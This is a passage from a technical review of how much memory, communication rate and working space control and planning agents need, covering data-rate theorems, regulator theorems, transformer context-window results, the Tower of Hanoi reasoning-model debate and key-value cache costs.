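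Earlier researchers had proved that fewer distinct messages are not enough. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that this number is sufficient even when the noise has no upper limit, as long as very large disturbances are rare enough. A constant delay in the messages doesn't change the number. If some messages never arrive, the rest must come often enough. With $a = 1.5$ and one-bit messages, they must arrive in more than about 58.5% of steps, fairly evenly spread, since $2^{0.585} \approx 1.5$.

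A system with several dimensions can be unstable in some directions and stable in others. If deviations in direction $j$ grow by a factor $|\lambda_j|$ per step (the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that replaces $a$), the same theorem holds with

$$a = \prod_j \max(1, |\lambda_j|).$$

Deviations in stable directions shrink on their own, so the agent needs messages only for the unstable ones. If deviations in three directions change by factors of 1.5, 1.6 and 0.5 per step, the two unstable factors give $a = 1.5 \times 1.6 = 2.4$, so the agent needs three possible messages per step. In bits per step, the rate must exceed the sum of $\log_2 |\lambda_j|$ over the unstable directions, where $\lambda_j$ is the factor for direction $j$.

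These figures apply when the agent knows how the system behaves. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, study controllers that are given only a range for each parameter. By their formula, a one-dimensional system with $a$ anywhere between 3.15 and 3.85 requires five possible messages at each step, although four would suffice for any known value in that range. An error in $a$ changes the predicted next state more when $x$ is farther from zero, so their best scheme divides the range of $x$ more finely far from zero than close to it.

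Touchette and Lloyd found the same limit in simulations of a chaotic system, the logistic map $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$. At $r = 3.7825$, small deviations grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, so to hold $x$ within an interval, the controller has to measure it to within about two thirds of the interval's width. Across about 10,000 simulated trajectories at each of four target points, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings came close to the limit. A controller with normally distributed sensor noise did clearly worse because it used its readings inefficiently.

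### Information received and information stored

The data-rate theorem limits what an agent receives at each step, which is separate from what it stores between steps. When an agent acts, it can draw on its memory state and its current observation. With $B$ bits of memory and $K$ possible observations, its action can therefore carry at most

$$I(X;C) \le B + \log_2 K$$

bits about the system. Either term can be the one that matters.

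An agent may need a steady supply of information but no memory. Suppose $a = 1.5$, the noise never exceeds 1 in size, and the agent observes only whether $x$ is positive or negative. Kostina and colleagues describe a rule that uses only this one bit. In its simplest version, the agent subtracts 3 if $x$ is positive and adds 3 if it is negative. If $x$ starts between −4 and 4, then $1.5x$ lies between −6 and 6, the correction brings it back to between −3 and 3, and the noise cannot push it beyond ±4. The agent applies the same rule at every step, so it needs one bit per step from its sensor and zero bits of memory.

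Storage is instead the tighter limit whenever the agent needs more information from the past than it can keep and will not observe it again in time. Suppose the agent sees the dial's exact position, which is three bits of information, but cannot turn the dial until ten steps later, when it can no longer see it. The entries in the table above then apply to its memory. With one bit of storage, it can at best leave two bits of entropy, however precisely it saw the dial. The signal in the corridor is another example.

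Unbounded noise creates a less obvious need for storage. An agent with finitely many memory states and finitely many messages can issue only finitely many different commands, so its corrections have a maximum size, which is 3 in the example. Once $x$ exceeds 6, it grows even if the agent subtracts 3 at every step, unless the noise pushes it back. If the noise is unbounded, a disturbance will eventually carry $x$ past any such threshold, and $x$ will grow without bound. Allowing more messages per step doesn't solve this problem as long as their number and the number of memory states are finite.

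The scheme of Kostina and colleagues avoids the problem by using memory without a fixed limit. Most of its messages give the sign of $x$, but at regular intervals one indicates whether $x$ is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and multiplies the range by a large factor at each step until the range contains $x$ again. The controller has to remember its place in the schedule and the current range, which can become arbitrarily large. Real motors have a maximum force, however, so in practice the actuator may limit control before memory does.

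Storage can sometimes make up for a low data rate. Okano and Ishii analyse controllers that use only a fixed number of recent readings and treat the uncertainty in each one separately. They note that a more general method, which also uses the correlations between readings, could stabilize some systems at a lower data rate.

### Uncertainty is only part of steering

A dial that always ends at 5 has zero entropy, even if it should be at another number. Touchette and Lloyd observe that an agent must be able to limit a system's entropy to control it, but that control requires more. Girolami and colleagues likewise object to using entropy as the only measure of regulation, since it does not distinguish one definite state from another. Some goals call for more entropy, such as shuffling cards to make their order as uncertain as possible.

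Stability is also a weak requirement. With $a = 1.9$ and noise of at most 1, one bit per step can keep $x$ within ±20. Two bits can keep it within about ±1.9, an improvement that the minimum for stability does not reflect. Information also limits other measures of success. Cao and Feito review results for feedback ratchets, devices that push microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force field on and off at the right moments. The extra speed a controller can gain from $I$ bits per measurement is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I}$, while the extra power is at most proportional to $I$.

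None of these bounds limits how large an effect a single bit can have. An agent deciding whether to open a dam needs very little information to change a whole valley. An agent pressing the reset button needs none, because the button is designed to do what the agent would otherwise need information to do. Judging what an agent with a small memory can bring about therefore requires knowing what its actions do.

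### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby proved a theorem much weaker than their paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In a strong sense, the title would imply that steering a complicated environment requires a memory large enough to hold a copy of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good responses can be as successful as any other without meeting that condition. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds that critics have found the paper's notions of "model" and "good" too loose.

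A model in Conant and Ashby's sense is a system that behaves like a simplified version of the one it regulates. An agent can meet this definition with zero bits of memory, using only its current observation. If it sees the dial's position and turns the dial back by that amount, it has a different response for each position, so its responses mirror the dial's positions.

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle. As Ruffini summarizes it, a controller in a linear system that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly, even when the system's parameters vary a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. This copy takes up memory. To cancel an unknown constant push, for example, the controller keeps a running total of past errors, and to cancel a steady hum it needs an internal oscillator at the same frequency. For nonlinear systems, the principle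 holds only under further conditions, and it does not cover an agent that only needs to succeed approximately.

Virgo and colleagues prove a version that applies to every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. They assume that the agent and environment are deterministic and that certain combinations of memory state and environment state are acceptable. An agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of acceptable combinations that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret each memory state $m$ as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $m$. They prove that these beliefs are consistent, meaning that after each action and observation, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the new observation leave possible. It may also include other states, which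 amounts to forgetting.

In the corridor, once the agent has read the signal, an observer can interpret memory state U as the belief that the treasure is at the upper end. A doorstop, the paper's own example, also counts as a regulator. It has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range and will remain there. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on memory. An agent with $B$ bits can have at most $2^B$ different beliefs in this sense, but one may be enough to regulate its environment.

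Ruffini instead measures how much information the regulator and the world share. He compares the length of the shortest program that reproduces the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. Suppose the regulator shortens this program by $\Delta$ bits. Under a prior that favours short programs, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times $2^{M-\Delta}$, where $M$ is the information they share. This bound makes pairs that share little information improbable but does not exclude them. For example, a simple clamp can hold the output of a very complicated world at zero, even though the clamp's program is too short to share much information with the world. The shared information can also lie in the regulator's fixed rules, which do not count toward its memory states.

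Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals in an environment whose state it can see, its policy contains an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. An outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices between goals, much as one can infer someone's beliefs from the bets they accept. Suppose an action succeeds with a probability the outsider does not know. The outsider lets the agent choose between two goals for 100 attempts, at most $k$ successes or more than $k$, and repeats the offer for different values of $k$. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so if it switches when $k$ is near 70, the probability must be about 0.7. Longer goals and more reliable agents allow more accurate estimates.

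The model that this procedure recovers may be stored entirely in the agent's fixed parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent in the example needs at most seven bits of memory to count its attempts, but none for the probability 0.7, which is the same after every history. An agent needs memory for its model when it has to learn during the task how its environment works. The results of Yamin and colleagues on environments that look alike apply to that case, where what the agent remembers must differ between the environments.

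## How much working space a plan needs

An agent that sees the full state of its environment still needs working space to plan, but it may need very little, even for a very long plan.

### A million moves from a few dozen bits

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. All the other discs must be on the middle peg before the largest can move, and then they must move again to sit on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ discs take $2^n - 1$ moves, and 20 discs take 1,048,575.

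The position takes up much less room. Each of the 20 discs is on one of three pegs, and the rules fix the order of the discs on a peg, so there are $3^{20}$ positions, or about 3.5 billion. An agent can store any one of them in 32 bits, and it can work out the next move from the position alone:

1. Start with the largest disc, whose target is the third peg.
2. If the disc is on its target, go on to the next smaller disc and keep the same target.
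3. If it isn't, make a note to move the disc to its target, replacing any earlier note. The smaller discs have to be out of the way first, so the target for the next disc is the peg that this move doesn't involve.
4. After the smallest disc, make the move in the note.

With three discs on the first peg, the agent notes "largest disc to the third peg", then "middle disc to the second peg", then "smallest disc to the third peg", and makes the move it noted last. For 20 discs, it needs only 14 bits to keep track of the disc it has reached, the target and the note. If it can see the pegs, it doesn't have to remember the position between moves.

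An agent could instead store the whole list of moves. There are six ways to move a disc from one peg to another, so each move takes three bits and the list takes about 3.1 million bits. The list saves the agent a short calculation at every move but needs nearly 100,000 times as much storage as the position.

### Searching with little memory

Few problems have a rule like this, so an agent usually has to search for a plan by trying sequences of actions in its model of the environment. The order in which it tries them determines how much it must store.

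Breadth-first search looks at every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, which guarantees that the first plan it finds is a shortest one. To go one move further, it must store all the positions at the current distance. If every position offers two moves and no two routes meet, there are about a billion positions at a distance of 30 moves. Depth-first search follows one line of moves to its end, then backs up to the latest choice and tries the alternative. It stores only the current line, which here is at most 30 moves. It may find a long plan before a short one, but an agent can prevent this by limiting the search to one move, then two, then three, starting again each time. The restarts roughly double the work in this example.

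Depth-first search can waste far more time when different routes lead to the same place. Suppose an agent on a large grid can move only right or up. It can reach 231 squares within 20 moves, but there are 1,048,576 possible 20-move routes. A search that records visited squares examines each one once, while a search that stores only its current route may follow every route.

In classical planning, an agent can take this exchange of time for space to an extreme. The agent knows the starting state, every action has a predictable effect, and a list of $n$ yes-or-no facts describes the state. There are $2^n$ possible states, and the shortest plan can have as many as $2^n - 1$ actions. Yet storage that grows only as $n^2$ is enough to find out whether a plan exists. To check whether it can get from state $A$ to state $B$ in at most $2^k$ actions, the agent tries every possible halfway state $M$.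 For each one, it checks first the path from $A$ to $M$ and then the path from $M$ to $B$, allowing at most $2^{k-1}$ actions for each. It splits these smaller checks in the same way, and the second reuses the storage of the first.

With 100 facts, there are 100 levels of questions. The agent stores three states of 100 bits at each level, or about 30,000 bits in total, while a table of all the states would have more than $10^{30}$ entries. But the agent may have to work through more than $2^{10{,}000}$ questions, so nobody could ever run the method to the end.

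PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using storage that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in this class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into a planning problem. A fast general method for planning would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, and most researchers believe no such method exists. On a hard planning problem, an agent that uses a memory-saving method will usually run out of time before space.

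Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, cite the Space Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that less capacity on its own narrows the range of tasks a system can solve. In their example, an agent that can hold only two symbols cannot detect the pattern in AABAAB, because that requires holding three.

### What a transformer can compute in its window

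Before answering, a language model can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in its context window and use them to produce later tokens. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation required a window that grew with the number of steps in the computation. Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that the window needs to grow only with the amount of memory the computation uses.

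Their theorem compares a transformer with a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of cells. At each step it reads one cell, rewrites it and moves one cell to the left or right. The transformer has a fixed number of parameters, each with a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. It may write as many tokens as it likes, but each new token depends only on the last $s(n)$ tokens, where $n$ is the length of the input. If $s(n)$ is at least $n$, so that the whole input fits into the window, then

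$$\mathrm{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathrm{SPACE}[s(n)].$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such transformers can solve with a window on the order of $s(n)$ tokens, and the right side is the set that Turing machines can solve with on the order of $s(n)$ cells. Fixed-size transformers whose window grows as a fixed power of the input length can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which include classical planning and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

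One half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by storing the last $s(n)$ tokens. The machine calculates the next token, which takes about as much space again. It then adds the new token, deletes the oldest one and erases its intermediate calculations.

For the other half, Li and Wang store the Turing machine's tape in a queue. A queue machine reads and removes the symbol at the front of its queue and adds a symbol at the back. A full context window works the same way, since the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. In their construction, each token records one tape symbol and the machine's internal state. An attention head, which fetches information from earlier tokens, reads the symbol from the oldest token, and the newest token supplies the state. The rest of the layer looks up the machine's rule and produces the next token. The transformer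 has one layer with one attention head, and a longer tape requires changing only how far back the head looks.

The simulation takes many tokens because the machine can work only at the front of the queue. When the Turing machine moves left, the queue must rotate almost all the way round, one token at a time, to bring the required cell to the front. Simulating $t$ steps in space $s$ therefore takes on the order of $t \times s$ tokens. A million steps on 1,000 cells could take about a billion tokens, although the window never has to hold more than about 1,000 of them.

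How much this saves depends on how much less space than time a problem needs. Li and Wang cite a 2025 proof by Ryan Williams that a Turing machine with several tapes can redo any computation of $t$ steps in space on the order of $\sqrt{t \log t}$. The space needed can therefore always be much smaller than $t$, if the machine is allowed to take longer.

The theorem describes how the window must grow with the problem. A window fixed at $n$ tokens can hold only finitely many different texts. A model that always chooses the same next token after the same text, and has no outside input or external storage, must therefore eventually stop or repeat itself.

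### Erasing finished reasoning

In an ordinary chain of thought, every step stays in the context, even after the model has no further use for it. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, present a method that erases such steps. The model learns to write three markers. One opens a sub-problem, another separates the working from the answer, and another closes the sub-problem. Let $C$ be the context before the sub-problem, $T$ the working and $A$ the answer, and let brackets and a bar stand for the markers. The erasure rule is

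$$C\,[\,T \mid A\,] \;\Rightarrow\; C\,A.$$

When the model writes the closing marker, the working and the markers disappear from the context and only the answer remains. Suppose the model has to add 17 × 24 and 13 × 31. It opens a sub-problem for 17 × 24, works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and gives the answer 408. Only 408 remains in the context when it starts on 13 × 31. A sub-problem can contain further sub-problems. Its answer can also open a simpler sub-problem that replaces it, so the model can reduce a long problem in stages without keeping the earlier versions in the context.

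Yang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. Satisfiability (SAT) asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) add conditions such as "for every value of $x$ there is a value of $y$", and they are PSPACE-complete. Einstein's puzzle gives clues about the colours, nationalities and pets in a row of houses and asks who owns the fish. In SAT, the model sets a variable to true, follows the consequences, and tries false if necessary. The full record of this search can grow as $2^n$ for $n$ variables, but with erasure the context holds only the current line of the depth-first search, which grows in proportion to $n$.

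The researchers ran known algorithms on these problems, recorded every step, and trained small transformers to reproduce the records. These transformers had 10.6 million parameters for the formulas and 25.2 million for the puzzle. The comparison models learned from the same records, including the markers, but erased nothing. All models had a context window of 2,048 tokens.

| Problem | Longest context without erasure (tokens) | Longest context with erasure (tokens) | Accuracy without erasure | Accuracy with erasure |
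|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50% | 100% |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25% | 97% |

The paper's text gives 61% instead of 73% for QBF without erasure. Guessing would solve about 20% of the puzzles. Even with erasure, the longest contexts for SAT and the puzzles exceeded the window, so the researchers cut them to fit. On puzzles with three houses, both methods reached 99%.

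Erasure also helped when space was not the constraint. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on QBF problems with three to six variables and let the context grow without limit. Both could then solve the problems, but the models that erased their working needed less computation in training to do so.

The paper also proves that for any Turing machine that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ cells, a fixed transformer using PENCIL can do the same work by writing on the order of $T$ tokens, with a maximum context length on the order of $S$. The model simulates the machine for a while, then writes a summary of the tape and erases everything before the summary. Like a good memory state on the ring, the summary must be enough to determine the next step, and the model must be able to update it from later steps alone.

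The total length of the summaries depends on how often the model writes them. Suppose $S$ is 1,000 and $T$ is a million. Summarizing after every step would take about a billion tokens. If the model waits until its context is about twice as long as the summary would be, it writes roughly one summary per 1,000 steps, for a total of about a million tokens. PENCIL therefore needs far fewer tokens than the queue in Li and Wang's proof, but its model has to recognize when to summarize and what to keep.

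### Computing between tokens

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that looping can shorten both the window and the chain of thought. They build on a later queue simulation by Li and Wang, which spreads the tape over several queues and takes only about $s^{1/k}$ tokens per machine step, for any fixed whole number $k$. A transformer that loops $L$ times per token can carry out $L$ steps of the queue machine per token. It needs a window of about $s/L$ tokens and about $t\,s^{1/k}/L$ tokens in total, as long as $L$ is at most on the order of $s^{1/k}$.

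For example, with a tape of a million cells, $k = 2$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the transformer needs a window of 1,000 tokens and writes one token per Turing-machine step, ignoring constant factors. But it runs its loop about 1,000 times for each step, so the total computation is the same as without the loop.

The total storage is the same too. Each run through the loop writes its result to its own part of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a transformer can use earlier tokens without recomputing them. The 1,000 positions in the window have 1,000 entries each, which together hold the million cells. The text in a window is therefore a poor measure of how much such a model can store, because the cache can preserve results that the model could not recompute from the visible text.

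Zhou and Lu assume that the cache already contains the input in the required arrangement. They don't count the resources needed to put it there or show that ordinary prompt processing would produce this arrangement. They also report no experiments.

### What the theorems assume

The constructions by Li and Wang and by Yang et al. use idealized attention, which puts all its weight on the tokens with the highest score. Practical transformers use softmax, a function that gives every token some weight, so irrelevant tokens can blur the result. Zhou and Lu show that their construction also works with softmax if the computer's arithmetic rounds very small weights to zero. They do not claim that current software meets all their conditions.

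The proofs also assume that the model never writes a wrong token, since a single error in the simulated tape could spoil everything after it. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Li and Wang chose theirs by hand. PENCIL's experiments show that small models can learn to erase their working, but the researchers had already marked what to erase in the training examples. Zhou and Lu suspect that learning may be harder for looped transformers, because training on text provides no examples of the steps between tokens.

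The upper limit on what a model can solve with a given window does not depend on these idealizations. If a fixed-size model's next token depends only on the text in its window, the model cannot solve a problem that requires substantially more space than the window provides, no matter how well it is trained or how long it reasons.

### Why reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. For the Tower of Hanoi, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had to list every move. They solved small versions, but their accuracy fell sharply at seven or eight discs and soon reached zero. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most of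 the models were well below their output limit. They failed at about the same number of discs when the prompt included a solution algorithm. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out exact steps, even when they were given the method.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured how much the models could write. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a list for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 discs about 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed well before this limit, but attributed this to a decision to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens,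 although the number of trials was small.

Such a program contains the whole plan in compressed form, and the computer that runs it keeps track of the discs. The result is good evidence that the models knew a method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out themselves.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded that the output limit could not explain the failures. They dropped all versions of the puzzle with more than 12 discs, and the models still failed. The solution for eight discs has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's rate, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. With 10 discs, it came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Stopping early would leave a list of moves incomplete, but it would not explain the wrong moves in these lists.

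The researchers also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts with random sampling, but never when it always chose the most likely token.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanations more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. The model no longer had to write a long answer or remember earlier moves. It still began to fail at around eight discs, with 10 attempts for each number of discs. Since a position of eight discs fits into 13 bits and every request contained it, a shortage of memory cannot explain the failure. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they did worse, with trouble starting at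 four discs. They mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Plan length did not explain the failures either. Apple's researchers had also used a river-crossing puzzle, and Lawsen pointed out that its larger versions had no solution because the boat was too small. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable versions. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs of people, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. All these tests used models from the first half of 2025, so the numbers of discs are not limits on later models.

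### A million steps in small pieces

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported that language models had completely solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. Its method, MAKER, divides the task into single steps and gives each to a separate agent. Each agent needs only the context for one move, so no model has to hold the full list of more than a million moves. This works because the position of the discs contains everything an agent needs to know about the earlier moves.

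Small contexts alone would not have been enough, because a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would almost certainly make an error in the first 10,000. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each step and accepts one only when it is ahead of every other answer by $k$ votes. It also discards answers that show signs of being unreliable.

To see how much the voting can help, suppose that each answer is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that all wrong answers are the same. The probability of accepting the wrong move is then

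$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.99/0.01)^k}.$$

With $k = 3$, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps without an error is about 34%. With $k = 4$, the chance of completing them all rises to about 99%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular position, more votes will not correct it.

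The experiment shows that language models can carry out a very long plan with little working space when software divides up the work, but not that they can discover such a plan. Optimal algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi have long been known, as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* acknowledges. Many tasks also don't divide as neatly into steps that an agent can take from the current position alone.

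### Dividing memory between a model and a plan

When an agent's learned model of its environment and its plan share a fixed amount of memory, more room for one means less for the other. Tamborski and Abel (2025), in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied this trade-off with a simulated agent that had 500 units of memory. Each unit could hold either a transition, which records what happened after an action in some state, or a node in the search tree the agent used to plan.

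The agent had to reach one of four goals in a corridor environment. More distant goals gave larger rewards, from 0.2 to 0.8, but each step subtracted 0.01, so the best possible return was 0.65. The agent saw a set of recorded transitions once, kept a random selection that fitted into its memory, and built a model of the environment from that selection. It then planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It planned only once, at the start. The experiment covered different divisions of the 500 units, with 20 runs for each.

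When the plan had very little memory, returns were close to zero because the search could not reach a goal. They became reliably positive once the plan had more units than there were steps to a goal. When the plan took up nearly all the memory, returns fell again because the agent could no longer store the transitions it needed to simulate the route. The best results came from a roughly even split, with about 250 units each for the plan and the model. The curves were not symmetric, which Tamborski and Abel take as a hint that planning may need somewhat more memory than the model.

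The problem was harder when the recorded data included many random movements, because the agent often kept useless transitions and lost necessary ones. The best goal is about 15 steps away, so an agent that randomly keeps 90% of the transitions has about a 21% chance of keeping every step of a given route. An agent that received only random movements always earned the lowest possible return, however it divided its memory. A better rule for choosing what to keep might help more than a better way to divide memory, but the experiment did not test one.

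In a second experiment, Tamborski and Abel divided an agent's memory between lasting and temporary knowledge. The agent gathered objects on an endless grid, where two kinds of object swapped their rewards of −1 and 2 every 150,000 steps. It estimated the value of its actions with two neural networks, a lasting one for knowledge that stays useful across such changes and a temporary one for the current situation. The budget of 500 now covered the networks' hidden units and a buffer of 52 past experiences. In earlier work, other researchers had split the hidden units evenly. With so little memory, an agent with an even split earned about 0.2 per step, averaged over 30 runs, while an agent with only 10% of the units in the lasting network earned about 0.3. An agent with no units in the lasting network did almost as well. With much larger networks and a buffer of 8,000 experiences, agents earned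 about 0.3 however the units were split.

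## What fits in a context window and how well it is used

The theorems on working space measure it by the number of tokens in a window and assume that the model reads each one correctly. In practice, a transformer stores far more data than the text itself, and it often gets worse at finding and combining facts as its input grows.

### What a transformer stores for each token

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In most layers, attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens. A head compares a list of numbers for the current token, the query, with a list for each token so far, the key. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of a third set of lists, the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new tokens arrive, so the software keeps them in the key-value cache. For each token, the cache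 takes up

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \ \text{ bytes},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers that use attention, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each, $d$ the head dimension (how many numbers a key or value contains) and $b$ the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Several query heads often share one key-value head, which makes $H$ smaller than the total number of heads.

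The table applies the formula to two open-weight models at two bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, appears in several of the experiments below. Qwen 3 Coder Next, from 2026, has ten times as many parameters, but only 12 of its 48 layers keep a cache of this kind.

| Model | $L$ | $H$ | $d$ | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 131,072 | 13.1 GB | 131 GB |
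| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 12 | 2 | 256 | 24,576 | 2.5 GB | 24.6 GB |

The last column is an extrapolation, since neither model's standard window reaches a million tokens. Llama's weights take up about 16 GB, and its cache exceeds that size at about 122,000 tokens, just short of its 128K window.

In an ordinary transformer, the key-value cache adds nothing to what the agent remembers, because the model could recompute it from the text. Llama 3.1's cache uses about a million bits per token, although 17 bits are enough to identify a token in its vocabulary of about 128,000.

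### Why long inputs cost more

The model has to read the whole cache to write each token, so the work of attention per token grows in proportion to the context length. When it first processes a prompt, it compares every token with every earlier one, so a prompt ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Long requests also take up more of the graphics processors' memory, so fewer fit at a time.

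*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of longer context windows on rented H100 processors. Generating a token with a 256K window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16K window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. On a small desktop machine, several models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts as at the shortest.

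Prices reflect only part of this difference. For prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half, according to its model page *GPT-6 Astra*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges the same rate per token across the entire window of Claude Fable 5.2.

By late 2026, a window of about a million tokens was common among leading models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four of its latest models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) gives one million for Gemini 4 Neon. Open-weight models vary more. Belcak and colleagues list a million tokens for GLM 5.2, 256K for Kimi K2.6 and 200K for MiniMax M2.7. By their estimate, *War and Peace*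 is about 753,000 tokens, so the largest of these windows could hold the whole novel.

### A state that does not grow

Recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size state that they update at each token, so the millionth token takes no more time or memory to process than the tenth. This suits a task like the corridor, where one bit of memory is enough over any distance.

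Copying an arbitrary text is much harder for them, because every token matters. Two texts that leave the same state behind lead to the same copy, so a network with $B$ bits of state can reproduce at most $2^B$ different texts. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it can therefore copy a random text of $n$ tokens with probability at most

$$\frac{2^B}{V^n}.$$

With a vocabulary of $V = 100{,}000$ tokens, a million bits can hold about 60,000 random tokens. Each token beyond that divides the best possible chance of a perfect copy by 100,000. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits per token because it is more predictable, but a long enough text will still exceed the capacity of any fixed-size state.

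Real networks reach difficulties well before this limit because of how they store things. In the linear-attention layers that many recent models use, each head's state is a matrix $S$. In the simplest version, the head stores a value $v$ under a key $k$ by adding $v k^\top$ to the matrix, and it looks the value up by multiplying $S$ by the key. If all keys have length 1, looking up key $k_j$ returns

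$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The sum is interference from the other pairs stored in the matrix. It vanishes only if the other keys are perpendicular to $k_j$, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys. No update rule can fully avoid this limit, because a matrix with 128 columns can exactly match at most 128 arbitrary pairs. Gated DeltaNet, a refined version, removes the old value stored under a key before writing a new one, and it lets old contents fade. This reduces interference but loses some older information.

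Experiments on copying and recall agree with the theory. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book was long enough, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2024) compared attention with gated convolutions, which, like Mamba, process text without a growing cache. It traced 82% of the difference in language-modelling quality to the ability to recall something from earlier in the same text. A 70-million-parameter model with attention was better at this than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

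Many current models therefore combine the two designs. Qwen 3 Coder Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer with full attention. Its 36 DeltaNet layers hold about 19 million numbers, or 38 MB at two bytes each, whatever the length of the input. The cache of its 12 full-attention layers exceeds 38 MB after about 1,500 tokens. If all 48 layers used the same attention as these 12, the cache would be four times as large and reach 98 GB at a million tokens.

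Other models limit some layers to recent text. As Belcak and colleagues describe them, Gemma 4 31B mixes layers that can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens with layers that can attend to everything, and Step 3.7 Flash does the same with 512 tokens, at a ratio of three to one. MiniMax M2.7 still uses full attention throughout. Hybrid models keep a key and a value for every token in at least some layers, so they can still look up an exact passage, but their cache still grows with the input, although more slowly.

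### Advertised and usable length

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the size of a model's context window from the number of steps a task requires and from whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. The length of text at which a model still answers well also differs from its window size, and depends on what the model has to do with the text.

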